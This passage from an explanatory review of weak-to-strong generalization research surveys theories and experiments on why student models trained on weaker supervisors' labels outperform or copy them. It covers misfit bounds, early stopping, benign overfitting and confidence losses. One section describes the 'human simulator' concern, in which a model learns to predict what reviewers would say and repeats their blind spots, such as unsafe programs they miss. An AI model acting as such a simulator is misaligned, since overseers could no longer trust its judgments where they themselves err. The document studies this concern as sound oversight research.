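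The experiments fully finetuned students of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas the earlier papers used frozen models. Students trained on the combined predictions of several supervisors had a lower test loss than students trained on the predictions of one, as the theory would suggest. On Amazon reviews, however, most of the students' loss was bias, the part that remains after averaging over training runs, and larger students improved mainly by reducing it. Cancelling the supervisor's random variation does not obviously explain this improvement.

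Xu and colleagues also prove an inequality for the misfit that ordinary finetuning minimises, though it measures both models' errors in the reversed direction. In practice, the direction of the loss made little difference. Across six supervisor–student pairs, reversing it raised accuracy for all six on one dataset of helpful replies, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, and lowered accuracy for five of the six on harmlessness data. The mismatch between Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem and ordinary training may therefore matter less than it first appears.

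### When disagreement makes the student worse

The same misfit makes the student worse than the supervisor if the supervisor still outputs 0.8*u* + 0.6*v* but the correct answer is *u* + 0.6*v*. The student still cannot express *v*, so it outputs 0.8*u* and the misfit is still 0.36. The 0.6*v* it leaves out is now correct, so its error is 0.40, compared with 0.04 for the supervisor. The student therefore loses 0.36 where it previously gained 0.36, even though the labels, the student and the misfit are the same.

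Li and Cai give an exact formula for the gain of a student whose available functions are all the weighted sums of fixed features. The gain is the mean square of the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express, minus the mean square of the part of the correct answer that it cannot express. Under realizability the second quantity is zero, so the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, misfit alone does not determine whether the student improves. In one of their examples, the misfit is 1 for both of two possible targets, but the student's gain is −1 for one target and +3 for the other. The inputs and both models' predictions are identical in the two cases, so the correct target cannot be determined from unlabelled data, however much there is.

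Charikar and colleagues deliberately produced such a reversal by having the eight-layer network supervise the two-layer one. The plot of gain against misfit became a mirror image of the original, and each unit of misfit now added about a unit of error. The same thing happened in the original arrangement when they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each. With so little data, the smaller network learned better features, and the eight-layer student did worse by disagreeing with it. A student's disagreements help only when it has the better representation, which a larger network does not always have.

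Without any assumption about what the student can express, a large misfit is, if anything, a warning. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a bound that needs no convexity or realizability:

student error ≤ (√(supervisor error) + √misfit)²

For a supervisor error of 0.40 and a misfit of 0.36, this bound allows a student error of up to 1.52, compared with 0.04 under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions. More misfit raises this bound.

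### Where the misfit comes from

The inequality takes the amount of misfit as given and does not explain its cause. The student might be unable to express the supervisor's mistakes, but misfit could also arise because training stopped early, a penalty kept the student's weights small, or the optimiser got stuck. Mulgund and Pabbaraju penalised large weights in their language experiments, and they note that the reversed loss is hard to minimise, so some of the misfit they measured may have little to do with what the larger models can represent.

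The cause of the misfit matters because some kinds of misfit disappear with more training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks in which the student outperforms its supervisor only if training stops early. If training continues, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor. For such a student, the misfit explanation is hard to distinguish from the claim that the student has not finished copying.

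Realizability is a problem for a different reason, because it assumes much of what the elicitation explanation is meant to show. For a frozen model, it means that some linear output layer on the student's existing features gives the correct answer every time, so finetuning on correct labels could in principle reach a perfect score. Burns and colleagues' probes were 72% accurate, which doesn't support an assumption that strong. Xu and colleagues avoid the assumption, but they acknowledge that existing theory doesn't explain quantitatively how pretraining shapes what a student represents.

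The misfit explanation also depends on what the student *lacks*, as in Xue and colleagues' example. Larger pretrained models can represent more, but this explains why they make better students only if something makes the supervisor's mistakes harder for them to fit than the truth.

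## Theories in which the student gains without pretrained knowledge of the task

Pretraining could make a supervisor's mistakes harder to fit than the truth, but a student might also fail to copy them for other reasons. Copying a mistake might force the student to fit other labels worse, training might stop before the student learns the mistakes, or there might be too few weak labels to learn them from. Theorists have shown that each of these can produce a gain in models with no prior knowledge of the task, including networks with random features and plain linear regression. These results matter for the elicitation explanation because its most cautious version says that a student without pretraining would not gain.

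### Correcting a label from its neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example of a supervisor that consists of two rules. The supervisor labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. These rules mislabel some documents, such as a negative review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time". A student can improve on the rules by correcting the wrong labels or by classifying the documents that have none.

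The argument depends on neighbours, which are inputs that resemble each other, such as paraphrases. Suppose the rules label 1,000 positive documents, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly, and a student copies 100 of the wrong labels. Those 100 documents have 240 neighbours among the correctly labelled ones. The student always gives neighbours the same answer, so it gets those 240 wrong too. Copying the mistakes gains it 100 matches with the weak labels but loses it 240, so it fits them worse than if it had copied none. The same reasoning extends to unlabelled documents, because the student's answers on them follow from its answers on their labelled neighbours.

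Lang and colleagues call the required property expansion. It holds if, for any sufficiently large group of wrongly labelled inputs, the share of correctly labelled inputs that neighbour the group is more than *c* times the group's share of all wrongly labelled inputs. If the supervisor mislabels a fraction α of a class, and the student treats all neighbours alike, copying mistakes worsens the student's fit to the supervisor's labels whenever *c*(1 − α) > α. For α = 0.2, *c* only has to exceed 0.25. The theorems also cover students that treat most but not all neighbours alike.

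The student needs no prior knowledge of sentiment here, but it must know which documents are alike. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rules exactly. A linear classifier did improve on the rules when it used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, so in that example the knowledge of similarity came from pretraining. Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked with finite data and report evidence for it in real datasets, though they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

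### Hard patterns that appear alongside easy ones

Suppose a supervisor can recognise a dog only by its face. It correctly labels photographs that show both a face and a tail, and a student trained on these labels can learn that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognise a dog from its tail alone, where the supervisor would have to guess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) argues that the gain depends on the overlap density, which is the share of examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. In their simulation, a student with very few such examples struggled even with the easy pattern. As the share rose, the student's accuracy approached the strong ceiling.

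But the student could also fit these labels by using only the faces. In the simplified model that Shin and colleagues analyse, the supervisor ignores the hard pattern, so it gives the same answer to every example that lacks the easy one. A flexible student could learn to do the same and copy the supervisor exactly. The theorem rules this out by assuming that correctly labelled overlap examples are neighbours of the mislabelled hard ones, and that the student treats neighbours alike. The theorem does not show that training produces such a student.

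### Learning the truth before the mistakes

Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that gradient descent can produce such a gain. Their artificial images have three patches, two containing signals and one containing noise. The supervisor is a linear network. It can use the easy signals but not the hard ones, because those appear with either a plus or a minus sign. On images with only hard signals, it is right exactly half the time. The student is a two-layer network with random initial weights.

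In the simulation, 40% of images had only easy signals, 30% had both kinds, and 30% had only hard signals. The supervisor scored 85%, as expected if it was always right on the 70% with easy signals and guessed on the rest. Three quarters of the images with a hard signal therefore had the correct label, so early in training the hard signals mostly pushed the student towards the correct answer. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, at some point in training the student gives the correct answer for every training image, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and has almost no error on new images.

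With 20,000 weak labels, the student's test accuracy rose to nearly 100% and then fell as training continued. In such runs, the student often ended up level with the supervisor or below it. Oh and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that this decline happens because the correctly labelled images contribute little to the loss once the student fits them, so the mislabelled ones drive most of the remaining training.

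The student could have expressed the supervisor's rule. Each of its units outputs max(*z*, 0), and max(*z*, 0) − max(−*z*, 0) = *z*, so two units can reproduce any linear function. The gain came from when training stopped, not from any limit on what the student could represent. The proof requires images with both kinds of signal to outnumber those with only hard signals by a large constant factor. The simulation still showed the effect with equal shares, so the requirement may be stricter than necessary.

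### How much early stopping can gain

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies early stopping in a simpler model that allows exact calculations. A random-feature network has two layers, and the first is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the weights on its features. The supervisor has a limited number of features and learns the best possible weights for them from correct labels. The student has far more features and trains only on the supervisor's predictions.

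A mathematician can split the supervisor's function into uncorrelated components, each of which the student learns at its own speed ψ. After training for a time *T*, the student has learned this fraction of a component:

1 − exp(−ψ*T*)

For example, suppose the truth lies in a component with ψ = 1 and the supervisor's mistakes lie in one with ψ = 0.01. At *T* = 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the mistakes. At *T* = 500, it has learned at least 99% of both.

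There is a limit to what this can achieve. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error cannot fall below the order of the square of the supervisor's, with the target scaled to have a mean square of 1. The reason is easiest to see when the target *t* is a single component. Let the supervisor's output be *w* and its error *L*. Because *w* is the best approximation that the supervisor's features allow, its error is uncorrelated with *w* itself, so

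E[*w* · *t*] = E[*w*²] = 1 − *L*

The supervisor's output therefore equals (1 − *L*) · *t* plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with *t*. A student that removed the entire remainder would output (1 − *L*) · *t*, which still has an error of *L*². With *L* = 0.40, that error is 0.16, the same reduction as in the worked example from Xue and colleagues.

Oliveira and Paquette work out when a student reaches this limit. Their inputs lie on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and the target has a degree *k*, which measures its complexity much as a polynomial's degree does. The student takes roughly *d* times as long to learn each additional degree. If the supervisor has *d*^α features and α is greater than *k*, its error is proportional to 1/*d*^(α − *k*), and the error of a student that stops training at the right time is proportional to the square of this quantity. For example, with *d*³ features and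 a target of degree two, the supervisor's error is proportional to 1/*d* and the student's to 1/*d*².

The stopping time doesn't have to be exact. If α is above the target's highest degree, the student gains as long as it stops training after learning that degree and before reaching degree α, where the supervisor's errors are concentrated. But someone without correct labels may not know the target's highest degree, and so may not know when the student has learned enough to stop.

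A target that mixes several degrees can prevent the student's error from falling to the square of the supervisor's. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the target is mostly of degree two, with a tiny part of degree four, and the supervisor has *d*⁵ features. By the time the student has learned the tiny part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's degree-four mistakes about the main part. The supervisor's error is proportional to 1/*d*³, and the best possible student's to 1/*d*⁵ rather than 1/*d*⁶. These results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones in high dimensions, which Oliveira and Paquette support with simulations but do not prove.

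### Fitting every label without copying every mistake

The student in Xue and colleagues' example gained even though it fitted its training labels almost exactly. Theorists call this benign overfitting.

High dimensions make this possible. Suppose that, apart from one useful feature, each input is a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A student can memorise a mistake of size 1 by adding a correction along the mislabelled input's direction, which shifts its answer to a new input by about 0.01. After 100 memorised mistakes with random signs, the shifts add up to about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The total shift grows with the number of mistakes, so the overfitting stays benign only while there are far fewer labels than dimensions.

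*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses weak-to-strong generalization in classification. Both models are linear and fit their labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, and the paper identifies a transition from random guessing to successful generalization. Memorisation does no harm here, but the gain comes from the student's features, which are strictly better than the supervisor's throughout.

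Oh and colleagues find the same transition in their two-layer student when data is scarce. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them and was about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000, it was more accurate than its supervisor, because there were enough images with both kinds of signal to teach it the hard ones. The paper proves a threshold for the number of labels needed that is tight up to a constant factor. Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only images. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so a student below the threshold could still outperform it.

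Oh and colleagues also tried a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each input was a pair of digits, either both odd or both even, and was labeled odd or even. They surrounded each digit with noise and darkened the digits 4 through 9 to make them hard to see. The student scored 1.4 points less than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more with 1,000, and 0.7 points more with 2,500. This fits the theory, in which more labels first help and then hurt. But each figure is an average of five runs, and the student's scores had standard deviations of between 1.2 and 4 points, so the trend is only suggestive.

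### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

Each of these students was stronger than its supervisor in some respect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi remove this advantage. Supervisor and student are both linear models with *p* weights, and both train until they fit their labels exactly, with no penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from *n* correct answers with random noise added, where *n* is less than *p*. The student learns from the supervisor's predictions on *m* new inputs.

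With *m* ≥ *p* labels, the student has enough equations to recover all of the supervisor's weights, so it becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, it recovers only the part of the weights that lies in the space spanned by its *m* inputs. It keeps more of the weights in directions where inputs vary a lot than in directions where they vary little. The student therefore outperforms the supervisor if the supervisor's signal is mainly in the high-variance directions and its noise mainly in the low-variance ones. If inputs varied equally in all directions, the student would lose the same fraction of signal and noise and could not separate them.

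The student therefore gains because its new inputs are scarce, not simply because they are new. How scarce they should be depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of the *i*-th direction fall as 1/*i*^α. For α between 1 and 2, a very large model gains at any fixed *m*/*p* below 1. For α between 2 and about 2.41, *m*/*p* must also exceed a threshold. In a simulation with *p* = 400, *n* = 200, α = 2.2 and moderate noise, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 38 labels and better with more; the predicted threshold was 34. The gain has to be zero at 400 labels, because *m* then equals *p*.

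This shows that a student can gain without greater capacity or early stopping, but the supervisor here is fairly easy to improve on because it fits noisy labels exactly and so absorbs much of their noise, some of which the student does not copy. A supervisor trained with a suitable penalty on large weights would presumably leave less noise to remove. Equal capacity is also not enough when Zeinalpour and Najafi give the two models different random features. The student then gains only if it has more features than the supervisor and either its labels or its features are scarce.

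### Which errors the student can remove

Most of these mechanisms remove errors that are in some sense accidental. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, make this precise for linear regression by splitting the supervisor's error into two parts. The first is variance, the error that depends on which sample the supervisor trained on. The second is structural deficiency, the part of the correct answer that the supervisor's features cannot express, however much data it has.

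The student copies the supervisor's variance in full along directions it has already learned, but strongly dampens it along the others. If the task occupies only a few directions and the student learns those first, most of the variance lies in the other directions, and the student filters it out. The student still inherits the supervisor's structural deficiency, even with unlimited weak labels.

Suppose the correct answer is *u* + 0.5*v*, where *u* and *v* are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The supervisor has no access to *v*. It outputs *u* plus random errors with a mean square of 0.15, so its mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.15 = 0.40. The student can use both features, but the weak labels contain no information about *v*. At best, the student filters out the random errors and outputs *u*, which leaves an error of 0.25. With correct labels, its error would be 0. PGR, calculated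 here from squared errors, therefore cannot exceed 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38.

Oliveira and Paquette find the same limit in their networks. When the target includes a degree-four part that the supervisor has too few features to learn, the error from that part remains at every stopping time, and the best student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

Wu and colleagues prove that a student will outperform its supervisor, and that PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's training set grows, but they assume that neither model has any structural deficiency. Under that assumption, the supervisor is weak only because it is noisy, and it would find the right answer with enough data. The theorem also covers a student with the same design as its supervisor. A small language model that labels science questions presumably makes errors from both noise and structural deficiency, and the theorem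 applies only to the errors that more data would remove.

A student does not always inherit its supervisor's structural deficiency. Oh and colleagues' linear supervisor could never use the hard signals, but its student learned them anyway. In the example above, *u* and *v* are uncorrelated, whereas many of Oh and colleagues' images contain both a hard signal and an easy one, and the supervisor labels these images correctly using the easy one. Its labels therefore carry information about a pattern it cannot detect. A student won't necessarily use that information. With unlimited labels, a linear student would reproduce the supervisor's use of the easy signal, even if the hard one were correlated with it. Oh and colleagues' student learned both because gradient descent strengthens any signal that predicts the labels, even if another signal already predicts them.

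### Is pretraining necessary?

The cautious version of elicitation is false as a general claim, because students can gain without pretrained knowledge of the task. Oliveira and Paquette's students have random features, and Oh and colleagues' students have random initial weights. This does not contradict Yao and colleagues, who limit their claim to language models.

It is much less clear that large language models gain in the same way. The theories with exact results describe linear models or two-layer networks, mostly on artificial data. Wu and colleagues defend this simplification by citing evidence that finetuning a language model behaves approximately like linear regression on features fixed at the start. If so, the theory is relevant, but the features it describes come from pretraining. Pretraining would determine which patterns the student learns quickly and which inputs it treats as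 neighbours, much as it narrows the search to a smaller subspace in Awano and Suzuki's model.

Some evidence supports this link. Among the pretrained image models that Wu and colleagues compared, those that performed better on a task needed fewer directions to retain 90% of their performance. According to the theory, a student can filter out more of its supervisor's variance when the task is concentrated in fewer directions. Early stopping and scarce labels might therefore work in language models because pretraining has already shaped the student so that it learns the truth first.

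Some of the language model results are also hard to explain without elicited knowledge. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest student models did about as well when prompted with five weakly labelled examples as they did after finetuning. Prompting involves no training, so early stopping can't explain the prompted result.

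## Third explanation: the student is learning to copy its supervisor

According to the copying explanation, the student outperforms its supervisor only because training ends before it has learned most of the supervisor's mistakes. Finetuning rewards the student for reproducing those mistakes. The student can learn very little about them from five weakly labelled examples in a prompt, but far more from finetuning on fifty thousand.

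### What unlimited weak labels would do

An exact copy of the supervisor has the lowest loss. The student will therefore become one, with a PGR of zero, if it can represent the supervisor's function, training finds the best fit, and there are enough labels to identify that function. Under these conditions, pretraining can change only how long this takes.

Each theory in the last two sections breaks one of these conditions. Charikar and colleagues' students gain when they cannot represent the supervisor, Medvedev and colleagues stop training early, and Zeinalpour and Najafi keep labels scarce. Under the copying explanation, a large language model can represent a small one's mistakes, so any gain must come from short training or too few labels and is therefore temporary. Burns and colleagues did train briefly, making at most two passes over the language data, five over 50,000 chess puzzles,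 and one over the reward modelling data.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised the same concern about human supervisors. A model trained on people's answers might learn to answer from its own knowledge, or it might become a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would say. Suppose reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe and always miss a certain kind of flaw. Both kinds of model give the same answer on every program the reviewers judge correctly. They differ only where the reviewers are wrong, and there the label matches the simulator's answer, so more labels from the same reviewers can only favor the simulator.

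### How much evidence a copy needs

How many labels this takes depends on how implausible the copy was to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing some data are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the data is under the first hypothesis than under the second. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, interprets weak-to-strong generalization in roughly these terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but pretraining has given the student a stronger prior expectation of the truth.

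Suppose a supervisor answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and the student considers two hypotheses about its labels. The first is that each label is the true answer with a 20% chance of being flipped. The second is that the labels follow the supervisor's exact rule. Each label has a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so each label multiplies the odds in favour of the supervisor's rule by about 1.65 on average.

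After 10,000 labels, the odds have shifted towards the copy by a factor of roughly 10^2,170. The student will still favour the truth only if its initial odds against the copy were at least that large. That factor corresponds to a rule that takes about 900 more bytes to write down than the truth. A small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, so an exact copy could easily be that improbable. A single systematic error, such as getting every long passage wrong, takes far fewer bytes to describe. If finetuning behaves even loosely like this, the student should learn the supervisor's simple, frequent mistakes early and its obscure ones late or never.

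An Alignment Forum post on weak-to-strong generalization, from around the start of November 2025, adds that a student with more hypotheses than its supervisor might still lack the one it needs to copy that supervisor. Suppose 90% of a supervisor's answers show the intended behaviour and 10% do not. A student whose only hypotheses are a model that always behaves well and one that always behaves badly will settle on the first, because it fits the data better. To copy the supervisor, it would need a third hypothesis with the 90–10 mixture. The post compares copying the supervisor to emulating an old games console, which takes much more computing power than the console had.

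The author concludes that imitation is guaranteed only when the student is much stronger than the supervisor, and expects the gain to disappear once the gap between them is large enough, given enough data. To prevent this, the author proposes treating each weak label as limited evidence and giving later labels less and less weight, so that the labels' total influence stays bounded. Weakening every label by the same amount would only delay the copying. The author admits that the formal details are rushed, and the post contains no experiments.

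### Accuracy that rises and then falls

If students gradually learn to copy their supervisors, their true accuracy should peak during training and then decline. Burns and colleagues saw this in reward modelling when the gap in size between supervisor and student was larger. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then started falling well before it had finished its first pass over the data. When the two were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training.

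Ordinary overfitting comes from training on the same examples repeatedly and memorising them. A student on its first pass has trained on each label only once. It could still memorise some of them, but if its accuracy on new test questions falls this early, that suggests it has learned a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that also applies to those questions.

To estimate the damage from this copying, Burns and colleagues picked the point in training where the student's true accuracy was highest. They acknowledge that this is cheating, because it requires correct labels. PGR at that point was higher than at the end of training by around 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 in the language tasks. A legitimate alternative is to stop when the student best matches held-out weak labels. In the language tasks, this scored 10 points below the cheating method, so it recovered only about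 5 of the 15 points.

Those 5 points plausibly reflect ordinary memorisation, which makes the student worse at predicting both new weak labels and true answers. The other 10 would then reflect patterns of error copied from the supervisor. Testing on held-out weak labels would not detect these errors, because the labels contain the same mistakes.

Students recovered so little of the gap in reward modelling that stopping training at peak accuracy would still leave most of it open. Copying could still be responsible for the rest, because a student can learn the truth and the supervisor's mistakes at the same time, and its accuracy rises as long as it learns the truth faster. The fall in accuracy after the peak therefore measures only the copying that happened late. Picking the best of many noisy test scores also exaggerates the peak a little.

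### Agreement on wrong answers

Student-supervisor agreement measures copying more directly. Suppose, as before, that the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes/no questions right and the student gets 75 right. If they give the same answer on 75 questions, the supervisor got at most 60 of those right, so both are wrong on at least 15. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

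For yes/no questions, the exact number of shared mistakes follows from the same three figures. A student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, so

shared mistakes = (agreement − student accuracy + supervisor error rate) / 2

In this example, the student shares (75 − 75 + 40)/2 = 20 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, or half. The student shares exactly half of the mistakes whenever its agreement with the supervisor equals its own accuracy, and more than half when agreement is higher than that.

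Some shared mistakes arise without copying. Some questions are hard for both models, and on a yes/no question two wrong models give the same answer. If the strong ceiling is 90%, the large model gets 10 questions wrong even with correct labels, and all 10 could be among the supervisor's 40. Up to 10 of the 20 shared mistakes might therefore have happened without copying. A better estimate of copying would subtract the mistakes that the ceiling model shares with the supervisor. Chess has less of this problem because a position usually offers many wrong moves, so two models are less likely to choose the same one by chance.

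### Rewarding the student for its own answers

If copying is what holds students back, weakening the incentive to copy should help. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. For each question, let *q* be the supervisor's probability of "yes", *p* the student's, and *h* the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. With CE for cross-entropy,

loss = (1 − α) · CE(*p*, *q*) + α · CE(*p*, *h*)

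The first term rewards the student for matching the weak label, and the second rewards it for being confident in its current answer. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This gives the student the extra information that the two answers are equally common, although it made little difference for most datasets.

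The loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label, (1 − α)*q* + α*h*. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "no", the blended label is 0.4 when α is 0.5 and 0.2 when α is 0.75, so it favours "no" in both cases. Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label short of complete certainty can stop the blended label from favouring the student's rounded answer. Weak labels can still change that answer indirectly, through what the student learns from other questions, but they presumably have most of their influence early in training. The method should therefore work well only if the student has found the right concept by then.

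The results fit that description. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning. The loss also reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formula above means that those students shared fewer than half of their supervisor's mistakes.

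This is good evidence that copying made the largest students much less accurate, but it's also good evidence for elicitation. The confidence term contains no information about the task except the balance between yes and no, so the student must already have had most of what it needed to correct those mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tried other ways of making copying harder. Several standard methods of restraining a model during finetuning, including stronger penalties on large weights and updates restricted to a small number of dimensions, brought no significant improvement. When they added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This isn't a clean test, because noise also makes the correct answers harder to learn, but it shows that copying less is not enough to make a student more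 accurate.

### Tests on open models

EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The group scored models by how reliably they ranked a true "yes" above a true "no", rather than by accuracy. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where there was a gap to recover.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on a one-sided *t*-test). Results for two other changes to the loss were no more convincing. One penalised the student for uncertainty without rounding its answers, and the other trained it only on questions where it was still unsure.

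EleutherAI also used the finished student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the large model on the new labels. A second student that copied those labels perfectly should do about as well as the first, and one that copied them imperfectly might do better. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In another experiment, the group looked for suspicious weak labels by training simple classifiers on the large model's activations, then dropped the 10% of labels that conflicted most with the classifiers' predictions. Training on the remaining labels generally did worse than ordinary finetuning.

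If copied mistakes caused most of the shortfall, some of these methods should have helped. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Much of the remaining gap would then come from what the ceiling model learned from its correct labels. But the group warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models. It assumes that training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a student 16 times larger than its supervisor used about 256 times the compute. The confidence loss also made little difference at comparable sizes in the OpenAI experiments.

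More elaborate methods depend just as much on what the student knows. One method found by Wen and colleagues' AI agents estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each question, then combines the weak label with the large model's own judgement. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences with small models but failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the preferences between replies that they extracted from the base model, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking the model would have drawn out stronger preferences.

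### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially steeply on questions the supervisor got wrong. The researchers call this surprising, since every student was trained to imitate its supervisor. A larger network can represent more functions, so it should be better at representing its supervisor's function. If capacity were the main limit on copying, larger students would therefore copy more.

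The finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes is the main evidence against a simple version of the copying explanation. It also goes against the Alignment Forum author's expectation, at least over the range of sizes tested. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student that disagrees with the supervisor on a yes/no question the supervisor gets wrong must be right. Copying fewer mistakes therefore means being more accurate on those questions, which is what all three explanations are meant to account for.

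One reading is that pretraining has made the true concept so easy for larger students to use that they adopt it quickly and are under less pressure to learn the supervisor's version. The other is that they had too few labels to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues allow for this second reading when they conclude that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with relatively limited data. They cite similar observations by Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Stanton and colleagues (2021), who found that students in distillation struggle to match a teacher's predictions even when they have the capacity.

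Scarce labels alone cannot explain why larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Students of different sizes learned from the same supervisor's labels, and larger models usually need fewer examples to learn a pattern, so they should have learned the mistakes sooner. They would copy less only if a small model's mistakes were harder for them to learn than for a student closer to the supervisor's size. This is plausible, since two small models might rely on similar crude heuristics. But then the trend would depend largely on the student's own representations, as it does in the elicitation and misfit explanations.

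However, the reward modelling curves show that students far larger than their supervisors can start to lose accuracy within a single pass. If larger students reach a higher peak before they decline, this is compatible with the finding that they copy less. A student that falls from a high peak can still share fewer mistakes with its supervisor at the end of training than one that barely surpassed it. In that case, agreement at the end of a short run is a poor guide to what would happen in a longer one.

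The chess results fit neither reading well. Larger students agreed less with their supervisor in chess too, so they weren't becoming better copies. But with the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly rose as students got larger, so those students weren't making much better use of what they knew either. Much of their additional disagreement must therefore have replaced one wrong move with another, or introduced new errors that cancelled out corrections elsewhere.

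A longer experiment could separate the two readings on yes/no tasks. It would keep training one large student on new weak labels, with no question repeated, and track what share of the supervisor's mistakes the student also makes. If the student was only short of data, that share should keep climbing towards 100%. If the share levels off early, either the student has correct knowledge that more weak labels do not override, or the student cannot represent the mistakes.

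## Changing the supervisor's mistakes while the student stays the same

Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the same student and change which answers its supervisor gets wrong. If gains depended only on what the student knows, two equally accurate supervisors should train equally good students. The misfit and copying explanations predict a better student when the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn. PGR can also be compared fairly here, because using the same student and the same supervisor accuracy keeps both ends of its scale fixed.

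### Mistakes the student can and cannot reproduce

Burns and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test on their science quiz. They recorded the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and trained linear probes on them. A supervisor's probe could use only the first *k* features, while the student's could use them all, so the student could reproduce any supervisor's rule by ignoring the rest. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

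The students barely improved on these supervisors. Students and supervisors agreed on many more test questions than the supervisors got right, so the students had copied a good share of the mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the data was limited and training included a light penalty on large weights.

For comparison, the researchers took the correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. The student was now much more accurate than its labels, even though it had the same features and knowledge of science as before and the labels were right just as often.

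They also combined the two kinds of mistake by taking a supervisor with 300 features and flipping some of its labels at random. The student roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its labels are then flipped. The labels are now 68% accurate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the student reaches about 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR measured from the noisy labels would be 12/22, or about 0.55, even though it has only removed the random noise and corrected none of the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

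### Six kinds of mistake at the same accuracy

Linear probes are a special case, so Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels on their ordinary language tasks. One set came from a real weak model. For the other five, they started from correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong, choosing:

- questions at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
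- the questions on which the ceiling model was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between the sets. Students overfitted much faster when the mistakes were on the longest questions than when the labels came from a real weak model. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

The labels with mistakes on the longest questions are especially hard to reconcile with the elicitation explanation, because they show that bringing out what a model knows is not enough to make it answer correctly. To reproduce these mistakes on a new long question, a student has to work out the right answer and then give the opposite one. A student that copies this supervisor well therefore uses its knowledge of the subject on every question, but still gets the long ones wrong.

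### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues kept the weak model's labels unchanged but made them trivial to predict. They added a line to every prompt in which the speaker said they thought the answer was correct or incorrect, matching the weak label, and asked what the model thought. The student could then match its supervisor perfectly by repeating one word from that line.

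Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks but did little on most. This may be because the student learns to repeat the stated label almost immediately, so the loss then rewards it for being confident in the supervisor's answer.

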